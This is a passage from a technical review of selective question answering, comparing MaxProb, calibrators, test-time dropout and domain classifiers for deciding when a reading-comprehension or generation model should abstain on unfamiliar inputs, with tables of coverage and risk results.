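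Coverage of unfamiliar questions hardly changes. Almost all the additional answers go to SQuAD questions that the system refused under MaxProb. The calibrator gives lower scores to answers to unfamiliar questions, so the developer can lower the threshold to accept moderately confident SQuAD answers without also accepting many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

People who ask unfamiliar questions gain very little from this. When the system does answer them, it is wrong about 40% of the time with either method, although its overall accuracy is 80%. Because the accuracy target applies to the whole mixture, high accuracy on easy questions can offset errors on hard ones. A developer who wants 80% accuracy for every group of users would need a different target.

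The calibrator's scores also matched the true frequencies of right answers more closely than MaxProb's did, and the match varied less between familiar and unfamiliar questions. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question, the calibrator was almost perfectly calibrated on both kinds of question.

### Running the base model thirty times

Test-time dropout is a stronger competitor to the calibrator. This method, from Geifman and El-Yaniv's comparison, runs a network many times with random parts switched off. Developers normally use dropout only in training, where it helps prevent the network from depending too heavily on any one part.

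Kamath and colleagues ran each question 30 times and built two scores from the results. With $\hat{p}_i(\hat{y})$ as the probability of the chosen answer $\hat{y}$ on run $i$, and $K = 30$ runs, they are

$$c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat{p}_i(\hat{y}), \qquad c_{\text{var}} = -\text{Var}\left[\hat{p}_1(\hat{y}),\dots,\hat{p}_K(\hat{y})\right]$$

The mean is high when an answer's probability stays high across the runs, and the negative variance is high when that probability changes little. The team also replaced the calibrator's five probabilities with their averages over the runs and added the variance as an eighth feature.

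| Method with dropout | Risk–coverage area | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative variance | 28.13 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Mean | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Mean, base model retrained with known OOD data | 17.72 | 59.6% | 30.4% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 17.84 | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known OOD data | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |

The mean alone, with no calibrator and no additional labelled data, slightly outperforms the ordinary calibrator (57.5% against 56.1% at 80% accuracy). The case for the ordinary calibrator is therefore largely practical. It needs only the output probabilities from one run of the base model, while dropout multiplies the model's running time by 30 and requires access to its internals.

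Combining the methods works best when there is enough compute, but their benefits overlap. Once dropout features are available, known OOD data add only 1.6 points of coverage at 80% accuracy and 0.7 at 90%. Retraining the base model and using the dropout mean does almost as well as the best calibrator at 80% accuracy but is more than four points behind at 90%.

The variance of an answer's probability across runs was a poor confidence score, as it had been in Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests on photographs, probably because it ignores whether the probability is high or low. An answer with a probability of 0.1 on every run has zero variance, so it ranks above one whose probability moves between 0.7 and 0.9. The top answer can have a probability that low when a reading task has thousands of candidate answers.

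### What the calibrator relies on

To find out which features mattered, Kamath and colleagues removed them from the ordinary calibrator and retrained it.

| Features | Risk–coverage area | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Without answer length | 18.60 | 55.7% | 29.3% |
| Without the top probability | 18.61 | 55.5% | 29.3% |
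| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3% | 26.7% |
| Without passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% | 24.2% |
| Without any probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6% | 0.1% |

The probabilities matter most as a group, but removing the top one makes little difference because it can often be inferred from the others. For instance, if the second-highest probability is 0.45, the highest must be between 0.45 and 0.55.

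The lower probabilities also carry information that MaxProb lacks. A top probability of 0.5 might mean that two candidates are almost tied, in which case the second may be a slightly longer version of the same answer. It might also mean that one candidate leads and the rest of the probability is scattered over hundreds of spans, in which case the model may have found little evidence for any answer. MaxProb gives both cases the same score, but a forest can learn that their error rates differ.

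Passage length is the more troubling feature. Without it, the calibrator loses 4.3 points of its 7.8-point gain over MaxProb and does no better than the retrained base model. Kamath and colleagues suggest that length helps because longer passages contain more candidate answers and because passage length differs greatly between datasets. The first reason would apply anywhere, but the second depends on the choice of datasets, three of which have far longer passages than SQuAD. The calibrator may therefore be partly identifying which dataset a question came from.

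The second model must do more than separate SQuAD from other questions, since a forest with the same features that was trained only to do that did worse than MaxProb. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if all the passages were equally long, and a deployed system may well receive strange questions about passages of ordinary length.

Two more features that seemed promising lowered coverage at 80% accuracy. Adding question length reduced it to 55.9%, and also adding the word overlap between question and passage reduced it to 55.5%. Kamath suggests that such features may mean different things in different datasets. In SQuAD, a long question offers more words to match against the passage, which makes a right answer more likely. In HotpotQA, a long question may join two conditions with an "and", which a model trained on SQuAD handles badly. A calibrator that learned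 the SQuAD pattern would become more confident on such questions, even though the model is more likely to get them wrong.

The choice of classifier mattered less. Logistic regression and a small neural network were both slightly worse than the random forest. Giving the classifier more information about the input seems a better way to improve the method. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) obtained higher coverage by adding the base model's internal representation of the question and passage.

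### Which unfamiliar examples help

The calibrator outperformed MaxProb in all 20 of Kamath and colleagues' pairings. The gains were larger when the known and unknown datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from web searches, helped each other most. NewsQA, the only other dataset without Wikipedia passages, also helped with both.

Xie and Wang published coverage at 80% accuracy for every pairing of OOD training source and test dataset in their version. Each column is an unfamiliar dataset that made up half the test, and each calibrator row is labelled with the source of its OOD training examples. The average of 57.7% excludes cells where the two match, because the calibrator there had examples from the test domain.

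| Score | HotpotQA | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 35.4% | 52.0% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| Calibrator, HotpotQA | 49.8% | 57.5% | 51.2% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Calibrator, NewsQA | 48.7% | 59.8% | 51.8% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Calibrator, SearchQA | 47.5% | 58.1% | 52.1% | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| Calibrator, TriviaQA | 49.1% | 59.3% | 52.5% | 67.7% | 66.6% |
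| Calibrator, Natural Questions | 43.8% | 56.4% | 51.8% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Perfect ranking | 78.5% | 75.3% | 62.4% | 81.9% | 77.0% |

TriviaQA and SearchQA are again each other's best source of outside examples, but only by about a point. Except for HotpotQA, the choice of known dataset changes coverage by at most three points. Examples from the test domain add less than a point over the best substitute, and for SearchQA and Natural Questions they add nothing. This is encouraging for developers who cannot foresee what users will ask, because almost any unfamiliar sample seems to work. Some recent systems are built on the assumption that this kind of transfer works. For example, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a calibrator fitted on TriviaQA and used on Natural Questions without refitting.

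Results on HotpotQA differ between the experiments. Kamath and colleagues found that no other dataset helped much with it, and attributed this to its multi-hop questions. In Xie and Wang's version, outside examples improved results on HotpotQA more than on any other dataset, from 35.4% to as much as 49.1%.

Their additional features might explain the difference. These features come from the base model's attention, which is how a language model weighs words against one another, and they measure how weakly the passage is connected to the question word that receives the least attention. They could reveal when the model fails to account for one condition in a two-part question. They could also be an indirect measure of passage length, because each word divides a fixed amount of attention among all the others, so longer passages leave less for the question. Removing the attention features lowered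 average coverage from 57.7% to 53.8%, close to what the original calibrator lost without passage length. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

### Where the advantage disappears

The calibrator clearly outperforms MaxProb only on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues showed this by varying the share of SQuAD questions from none to all in both the calibrator's training data and the test data.

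Xie and Wang's calibrator helped mainly on the mixture, where it reduced the area from 20.25 to 18.23. On SQuAD questions alone, the area fell only from 6.58 to 6.41. On unfamiliar questions alone, it rose slightly, from 44.13 to 44.18, and coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 10.0% to 7.2%. The calibrator had learned to rank unfamiliar answers lower relative to familiar ones, but not to pick out the good answers among the unfamiliar. A service whose users all ask unfamiliar questions would gain nothing from it, and could answer very few questions reliably with or without it.

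In the test of different mixtures, the calibrator's training data always contained the same proportion of familiar questions as the test data. A developer would have to guess that proportion, and it might change over time. Kamath and colleagues did not test what happens when the guess is wrong.

The calibrator also performs worse than retraining when the developer has examples from the domain that users will ask about. Adding these examples to the base model's training data and using MaxProb gave an average area of 16.35, compared with 17.87 for a calibrator trained on the same examples. Retraining can correct wrong answers, as it did especially on SearchQA, whereas a calibrator can only withhold them.

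Not every kind of extra training data has this effect. Training the base model on questions that have no answer in the passage left the calibrator's area practically unchanged, at 18.38. Retraining is also not always possible. Ye and Durrett point out that some models are available only as a service, so a developer can see the outputs but cannot change the model. A calibrator built on output probabilities still works if the service returns those probabilities.

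### Mistakes in the marking

Every result here depends on exact match, and many of the confident "errors" described earlier (62 of 100 on TriviaQA and 34 of 100 on HotpotQA) were acceptable answers. In both samples, NewsQA was the calibrator's known dataset.

The opposite problem appeared among answers that exact match marked right but the system withheld. In 25 of 100 such cases on TriviaQA, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer. TriviaQA's creators matched questions to web text automatically, so the text may not support the answer. In one case, the question concerned several breeds, but the passage mentioned only two of them. The base model still gave the expected answer, and withholding it was arguably the better decision.

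Exact match also determined the calibrator's training labels. SQuAD accepts more alternative answers per question than many of the other datasets, so the calibrator may have partly learned that unfamiliar questions are marked more strictly. This is unlikely to be the main thing it learned, because MaxProb stayed overconfident on those questions even when every question had only one accepted answer.

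## Why not detect unfamiliar questions and refuse them all?

Refusing every unfamiliar question would throw away many right answers, and the system would still show its wrong answers to familiar ones. The base model trained on SQuAD was right on 38.9% of the questions in the five other datasets, on average, and wrong on 19% of new SQuAD questions. On a test set of 8,000 questions, half of them from SQuAD, these rates give the following counts:

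| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 3,238 | 762 |
| Unfamiliar questions | 1,556 | 2,444 |

A domain classifier, also called an outlier detector, estimates whether a question is unfamiliar (its row in the table), while a calibrator estimates whether the system's answer is right (its column). A system that refused every question in the lower row would withhold 1,556 right answers and show 762 wrong ones, even if its domain classifier made no mistakes.

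A domain classifier does have a practical advantage over a calibrator. A developer can train it with only a set of familiar questions and a set of unfamiliar ones, whereas training a calibrator requires the correct answer to every training question.

### The 2020 test

Kamath and colleagues expected that refusing all unfamiliar questions would be "too conservative", and they tested this. They kept the calibrator's random forest, seven features and training questions, and changed only the labels, so that the forest learned to tell SQuAD questions from the known OOD ones. They then used the forest's estimated probability that a question came from SQuAD as the confidence score.

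With this score, the system could answer 37.9% of the even mixture at 80% accuracy and 14.3% at 90%. Both figures are well below MaxProb's, and MaxProb needs no second model.

Kamath and colleagues correctly conclude that a domain classifier cannot pick out the unfamiliar questions that the base model would get right. But this can't fully explain their classifier's poor results, because one that identified unfamiliar questions without mistakes would have done much better at 80% accuracy.

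### What a perfect domain classifier could do

Suppose a classifier identifies every question's domain correctly and gives the same score to all the questions within a domain. The system answers SQuAD questions first, in random order, and is right on 81% of them. Once it has answered them all, coverage is 50%, and the system can add a few unfamiliar questions before accuracy drops to 80%. If $x$ is the share of all questions that it can add, then

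$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.389\,x}{0.5 + x} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.012$$

so coverage at 80% accuracy is about 51%. Coverage at 90% accuracy is zero. The classifier cannot rank the SQuAD questions against one another, so accuracy stays at 81% however few of them the system answers (apart from lucky runs at the very start).

| Confidence score | Risk–coverage area | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
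|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier, as tested | 24.23 | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Perfect domain classifier, calculated | 25.5 | 51% | 0% |
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |

The 51% is partly luck, because the base model's accuracy on SQuAD happens to be just above the target. With a target of 82%, the perfect classifier's coverage would also fall to zero.

Surprisingly, the real classifier beats the perfect one on two of the three measures. The real classifier's features include the base model's top five probabilities, so the questions it scores as most like SQuAD are probably also ones the base model answers with high confidence. That would give it some ability to rank questions within SQuAD, which a perfect domain classifier lacks by definition.

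At 80% accuracy, the detector's coverage is 13 points below the perfect classifier's, so it must often have mistaken the domain. A random forest trained on SQuAD's short passages and NewsQA's long ones will tend to treat length as a sign of an unfamiliar domain, and then mistake Natural Questions, which also has short passages, for SQuAD. The 2020 test therefore combines a poor detector with a poor way of using one, and building a better detector would fix only the first problem.

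### A separate threshold for each domain

Knowing for certain which domain each question came from would help considerably if the system had another way to rank questions within a domain. The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose the system answers every SQuAD question, plus the unfamiliar questions whose MaxProb is above the threshold that gave 90% accuracy on the mixture. In a test set of 8,000, about 540 unfamiliar questions are above that threshold, and the system answers 71% of them correctly. Overall, it answers 57% of the questions with 79.8% accuracy, which is about what the calibrator achieves.

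To meet a stricter accuracy target, a system could refuse all unfamiliar questions and answer only the SQuAD questions whose MaxProb score is above the threshold that gives 80% accuracy on the mixture. It would then answer about 30% of all questions and get 92.5% of those right. The calibrator answers 29.4% of all questions at 90% accuracy.

So a perfect domain classifier combined with MaxProb would be at least as good as the calibrator, and finer tuning of the two thresholds would probably make it better. Nobody has a perfect classifier for questions the developer did not foresee. But the check shows that information about the domain is useful, and that the problem with blanket refusal is the rule of refusing every unfamiliar question.

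### Combining the two estimates

A system that is unsure of the domain can weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{in})\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{in}) + P(\text{out})\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{out})$$

Here $P(\text{in})$ is the domain classifier's estimated probability that the question is in-domain, and $P(\text{out})$ is $1 - P(\text{in})$. The other two terms are the base model's accuracy at a given confidence level on in-domain and out-of-domain questions. At a MaxProb of 0.6, accuracy was about 80% on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets.

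| $P(\text{in})$ | Estimated chance of a right answer | The same, if every unfamiliar answer counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76.5% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 48.5% | 8% |

All three questions have the same MaxProb, but their estimates differ by up to 28 points. The last column sets $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{out})$ to zero, which is equivalent to refusing every unfamiliar question. This barely changes the estimate for a question that is almost certainly familiar, but lowers it from about 50% to nearly zero for a question that is almost certainly unfamiliar.

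The formula is difficult to apply because a developer can measure $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{in})$ on held-out questions but has to estimate $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{out})$ from whatever known OOD data there is. The base model did far better on TriviaQA than on SearchQA, so an estimate from TriviaQA would be much too high for SearchQA's *Jeopardy!* clues.

A calibrator can learn something like this weighting without a separate domain estimate, since passage length is a clue to the domain. But weighting explicitly lets a developer inspect and replace each part.

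### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported the fullest test of the combined approach in language systems in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. One of their models was trained on BBC articles to summarise news. They tested it on articles from CNN, the *Daily Mail* and other news publishers, and on Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues. A second model translated English into French.

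The usual confidence score for such models is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own output. Perplexity was a poor guide to whether a text was unfamiliar. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen outside text gets a higher outsider score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity scored 0.42 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, so the model tended to be more confident about them than about the familiar BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

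Ren and colleagues built better detectors from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. In one version, a simple classifier learns to separate the embeddings of BBC articles from those of general web text. It scored 0.997 on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Another version takes the distance of a text's embedding from the centre of the BBC embeddings and subtracts its distance from the centre of the web-text embeddings.

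The classifier was usually better at detecting out-of-domain summaries, but it scored other publishers' news about the same as chat dialogues. The distance score placed that news between the BBC articles and the dialogues, so Ren and colleagues used this score to decide when to abstain. The model still summarises texts close to its training domain fairly well, and a detector that only labels texts as out-of-domain doesn't measure how close they are.

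They then asked which score best predicted people's ratings of summary quality. The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Score | BBC articles only | All sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance score (from the output) | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two rankings | 0.250 | 0.415 |

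Among BBC articles, the distance score barely predicts quality, just as a perfect domain classifier cannot rank SQuAD questions. On the mixture, it beats perplexity, and combining the two works better than using either alone. For translation, the distance score did worse than perplexity on the mixture (0.195 for the input version, against 0.286), but their sum again did best, at 0.361.

Refusing every text from outside the training data would have discarded some of the translation model's best work. Legal texts came from outside that data, though none of the detectors identified them as such, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.51. The model translated them well, perhaps because they shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and the combined score correctly placed them among the last to be rejected.

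### Better detection can mean worse abstention

Researchers who work on image classifiers have studied the combined problem under the name of selective classification with out-of-distribution data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, set a cost for each prediction that the system accepts:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{familiar input, right label} \\ \beta & \text{familiar input, wrong label} \\ 1-\beta & \text{any unfamiliar input} \end{cases}$$

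The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how bad it is to mislabel a familiar image compared with accepting an unfamiliar one. Rejecting a familiar image does little harm if the classifier would have mislabelled it anyway. The system therefore has to separate correct answers to familiar inputs from everything else, whereas an outlier detector has to separate all familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

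Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers can be conflicting goals. An "energy" score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the raw scores, so it keeps their overall level, which the softmax removes. In a test with 200 categories of photograph, energy was slightly better than the top softmax probability at separating unfamiliar photographs from correctly labelled familiar ones, with an average AUROC of 92.1 against 91.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. But it was worse at separating wrong labels from right ones among familiar photographs, scoring 82.1 against 90.4.

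A later benchmark points the same way. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many measures of uncertainty on ImageNet photographs. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but several methods clearly outperformed it at detecting images from very different sources. (The two tests also used different kinds of uncertainty score, so the contrast is not purely one of task.)

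Xia and Bouganis proposed keeping the softmax score and adjusting it. They take the model's uncertainty, the gap between its confidence and the maximum possible, and multiply it by a factor that stays near 1 for ordinary inputs and grows as a second score indicates that the input is unfamiliar. In one version, this raised the average AUROC for unfamiliar inputs from 91.8 to 93.4, while performance at spotting ordinary mistakes fell by less than 0.2 points. But when the model is completely confident, its uncertainty is zero and multiplying has no effect, so the system accepts the input however unfamiliar it is.

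### The optimal rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best possible rule looks like. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of refusing a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering an unfamiliar one. A wrong answer to a familiar input costs what is left, $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. The system should refuse an input $x$ when

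$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term is the chance that the best label is wrong if the input is familiar. The second contains the density ratio, which measures how much more common such an input is outside the training domain than inside it. The rule adds the two terms, so either can be large enough to make the system refuse.

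With both costs set at 0.2, for example, the rule gives these decisions:

| Confidence | Density ratio | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 | Answer |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43 | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26 | Refuse |

Two older rules are special cases of this one. If answering an outsider carries no penalty ($c_{\text{out}} = 0$), the second term disappears and the rule becomes Chow's, which refuses whenever confidence is too low. If the two costs add up to 1, ordinary mistakes carry no penalty, so the first term disappears and the rule becomes pure outlier detection, which refuses whenever the density ratio is too high.

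Confidence alone can fail badly here because the model divides its probability among the labels it knows. Take a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs, and show it pictures that may contain a bird:

| True chance of cat, dog, bird | Model's probabilities for cat, dog | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.5%, 0.5%, 99% | 50%, 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.9%, 0.1%, 99% | 90%, 10% | 0.9 |

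Even a perfectly trained classifier gives the first two pictures the same confidence, though the second is almost certainly a bird. The third is just as likely to be a bird but gets the highest confidence, so no confidence threshold can refuse the third and keep the first. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that when a single label is missing from training, as here, a confidence threshold can disagree with the best rule whatever value the developer picks.

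Span selection is open to the same failure, since its probabilities also have to add up to one.

### Learning the rule from data

The density ratio is hard to estimate because a developer who has never seen the outside inputs cannot measure how common they are. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) first derived a similar rule for a slightly different goal, in which the system must accept at least a set share of familiar inputs. The best score is again a weighted sum of the error risk and the density ratio, and the weights do not depend on how many outsiders there are. They then proved that no learning method is guaranteed to come close to this rule from familiar data alone, however much of it there is, because the same familiar sample is compatible with every possible kind of outsider, and different outsiders call for different refusals.

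The proof covers methods that assume nothing about the unfamiliar questions. One way around it is to log unlabeled inputs from a deployed system and learn the ratio by comparing this mixed sample with the familiar data.

Kamath and colleagues assumed less than that, since their developer has outside examples only from the wrong domain. Results on images suggest that density ratios transfer poorly in such cases. Narasimhan and colleagues trained one of their methods on familiar photographs mixed with outside ones, and two others on familiar photographs alone. When the outside photographs in training came from a different source than those in the test, the methods trained without them often did better. On pictures of house numbers, for instance, the paper's version of the risk–coverage area (lower is better) was 0.289 for the method trained with outside photographs, 0.223 and 0.204 for the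 two trained without them, and 0.318 for plain confidence. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator, however, did gain from examples of the wrong domain. Predicting errors may carry over to new domains more easily than recognising outside examples does, though the experiments on photographs and on reading are too different to confirm this.

### What counts as a mistake

This theory penalizes a system for every unfamiliar input it answers, so it does not carry over directly to reading systems. The penalty is reasonable for these image classifiers, because Xia and Bouganis define an unfamiliar image as one whose true label is not among those the model knows. If a classifier of pet breeds receives a photograph of a car, every label it can give is wrong.

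A reading system can answer an unfamiliar question correctly. The answer to a trivia question is normally somewhere in the passage, and the base model can select it like any other span. In the 2020 experiment, with MaxProb's threshold set for 80% accuracy, 62% of the answered questions came from SQuAD, the familiar dataset, and 92.5% of those answers were right. If every answer to an unfamiliar question counted as a mistake, MaxProb's accuracy would fall from 80% to 57%, and the calibrator's from 80% to 60%.

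If correct answers count equally for in-domain and out-of-domain questions, the system should estimate $P(\text{correct})$ over the mixture of both and refuse when it is too low. This is Chow's rule with probabilities that account for out-of-domain questions. A question's domain matters only as evidence about whether the answer is correct.

How a system is scored also affects how people train it. Kamath and colleagues mention a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that uses known out-of-domain examples to train a model to spread its probability evenly over all the labels when an input is unfamiliar. This makes unfamiliar inputs easy to detect, but it would also lower the model's confidence in its correct answers to them, which a reading system should keep. For future work, Kamath and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for signs that it can handle a new kind of input, as well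 as signs that the input is new.

### When refusing them all is right

As the base model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions approaches zero, the two ways of counting give the same result, and blanket refusal loses nothing. It can also be right at higher accuracies if mistakes are expensive. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $k$, and a refusal costs nothing. Answering is worthwhile on average if

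$$p - (1-p)\,k > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad k < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. The 2020 accuracies give these limits:

| Answers shown | Share right | Worthwhile if a mistake costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| All SearchQA clues | 18.0% | 0.2 |
| All unfamiliar questions | 38.9% | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar, calibrator set for 80% overall | 59.6% | 1.5 |
| Unfamiliar, calibrator set for 90% overall | 72.3% | 2.6 |
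| Familiar, calibrator set for 90% overall | 94.4% | 17 |

If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should still answer the familiar questions on which it is confident. But even the most carefully selected group of unfamiliar answers in the table is far too inaccurate to be worth giving, so refusing all unfamiliar questions is sensible unless the developer can find a much more reliable subset. If the harm and the good are equal, refusing them all loses answers that are worth having.

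Blanket refusal also suits assistants that are meant to answer only from a fixed collection of documents. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies filters for such systems, which search for relevant documents and have a language model write an answer from them. Here "out-of-domain" means that the collection cannot support an answer, not that the question is unlike the training data. A properly grounded answer is therefore impossible, though a language model may still produce a fluent reply from loosely related documents.

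Their filter turns each question into an embedding and keeps only a few directions, either those along which the documents vary most or those that best separate relevant questions from irrelevant ones. A simple classifier or a vote among the nearest training questions then decides whether the question is relevant. If no training questions are nearby, the voting version treats the question as out of domain. Across 16 subject areas, including COVID-19 vaccines and substance use, such filters performed competitively with language models instructed to judge relevance, and they were faster and cheaper to run. People who rated an unfiltered system's answers found that out-of-domain questions mainly made the answers less relevant.

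One of the test sets came from 4chan users who had attacked a vaccine chatbot. The document collection could answer some of their questions, although all of them had seemed out of scope, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues labelled 201 by hand. Even with a fixed document collection, the source of a question does not reliably show whether the system should refuse it.

### How well detectors work on language now

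Refusing every unfamiliar question can work only as well as the detector that identifies them, and detectors for text still work better on some tasks than on others. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual average over a text's embeddings with a method that uses information in individual tokens. They report that, at a true positive rate of 95%, the new method reduced the false positive rate from 27.8% to 4.7% for news summaries. For English–French translation, the rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so the detector still often confused familiar and unfamiliar sentences.

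Part of the difference is probably due to the type of text. Ren and colleagues note that their translation data consist of single sentences, which vary less between sources than whole documents do.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes two other approaches for large language models. One measures the angle between a text's embedding and those of familiar texts, a simple method that works very well. The other compares the probability that a model gives to a text before and after fine-tuning, the training that adapts it to a task. A text that fine-tuning has made much more probable is likely to belong to the task's domain. This comparison in effect estimates the density ratio, using the original model to approximate the distribution of text outside the domain.

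Both approaches need a definite set of familiar texts. Fine-tuning supplies one, and so does a fixed collection of documents. A general-purpose model trained on much of the web has no obvious equivalent, so a developer who wanted it to refuse unfamiliar questions would first have to decide what counts as familiar.

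## Did the calibrator's advantage hold up in later tests?

The calibrator's advantage mostly held up on test sets that mix familiar and unfamiliar questions, as the 2020 experiment's did. The main negative result comes from a study that tested the two kinds of question separately. Later results do conflict with the 2020 experiment on the narrower question of whether the calibrator needs unfamiliar examples in its training data.

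### Giving the calibrator more information

The 2020 calibrator's only information about the text itself was the length of the passage. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues kept the general design and added the base model's internal representation of the question and passage. BERT's embedding of each token has 768 numbers, and averaging over all $n$ tokens gives a single embedding for the whole input:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{i,k}$$

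Here $h_{i,k}$ is the k-th number in the embedding of token i.

They also tried paraphrases. A translation program turned the passage or the question into French or German and back into English, the base model processed the result, and the calibrator received the embeddings of both versions. The paraphrases were imperfect. Of 100 questions that the team checked by hand, 71 kept their meaning, 12 changed it and 17 were hard to judge. (One recurring fault was in names, as when John Calvin came back as Jean Calvin.)

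The base model was again trained on SQuAD. One calibrator was trained on questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, and another on questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions. Each was tested on the four datasets that had not been used to train it or the base model. The table gives coverage at 80% accuracy on those four datasets.

| Confidence score | Calibrator trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA | Calibrator trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions |
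|---|---|---|
| MaxProb (no calibrator) | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| 2020 features, including dropout | 39.7% | 51.5% |
| Embedding only | 41.6% | 54.3% |
| Embedding and 2020 features | 42.7% | 56.5% |
| The same, with paraphrased question | 42.5% | 55.9% |
| The same, with paraphrased passage | 43.9% | 57.6% |

With the 2020 features, the calibrator beats MaxProb by 1.4 points in the first column and 5.6 in the second. The best version beats it by 5.6 and 11.7 points, so most of its gain comes from information the original calibrator lacked.

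The coverage levels are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. To answer 57.6% of the questions at 80% accuracy, a system must get at least 46% of all the questions right, but the 2020 base model averaged 38% on the same four datasets. The 2021 test must have had easier questions, more lenient marking or a better base model, so only the differences between rows are safe to use.

The calibrator's gain here is also odd, since the test contained no SQuAD questions and the 2020 calibrator did little when every question was unfamiliar. It probably gained because the four datasets differ so much from one another. The 2020 model, for example, was far more accurate on TriviaQA than on SearchQA. When such datasets are pooled, a calibrator can gain by ranking answers from the harder ones below answers from the easier ones, much as it ranks answers from a single unfamiliar dataset below those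 from SQuAD.

The embedding seems well suited to that job. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of SQuAD and HotpotQA questions, a straight line could almost separate the two datasets, while right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart. An embedding from a BERT model with no training in question answering worked nearly as well as the base model's own. A calibrator using only this generic embedding correctly labelled 62.3% of answers on the four new datasets as right or wrong, compared with 63.7% using the base model's embedding, 61.2% using the 2020 features and 56.8% using MaxProb. A developer with a few thousand marked answers could therefore build a useful calibrator for a model whose probabilities are hidden.

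### Seventeen datasets and no clear winner

Varshney and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2022, finding that no abstention method they compared "consistently and considerably" outperformed MaxProb across familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial data. They used 17 datasets covering three tasks: question answering, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and duplicate detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same).

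For question answering, BERT was trained on SQuAD and tested on the same five unfamiliar datasets as in the 2020 experiment. The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Method | SQuAD | Five unfamiliar datasets, averaged | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
| Calibrator with 2020 features | 6.15 | 45.93 | 33.27 |
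| The same, with graded targets | 6.25 | 45.94 | 33.18 |
| Calibrator that reads the raw text | 14.72 | 60.31 | 47.87 |

The graded version learned to predict a number instead of a yes or no, which made almost no difference. Its target was 0.5 plus half of MaxProb for a right answer and 0.5 minus half of MaxProb for a wrong one, so a wrong answer with a MaxProb of 0.9 had a target of 0.05, and one with a lower MaxProb had a target closer to 0.5.

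The calibrator in the last row, a second BERT model that received the full text of the input but no probabilities, clearly failed. In 2020, a BERT model trained on SQuAD was wrong on about 61% of questions from these five datasets, so an area of 60.3 is about what random ranking would give. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the text of questions a model gets right doesn't differ enough from the text of those it gets wrong for a classifier to learn the difference.

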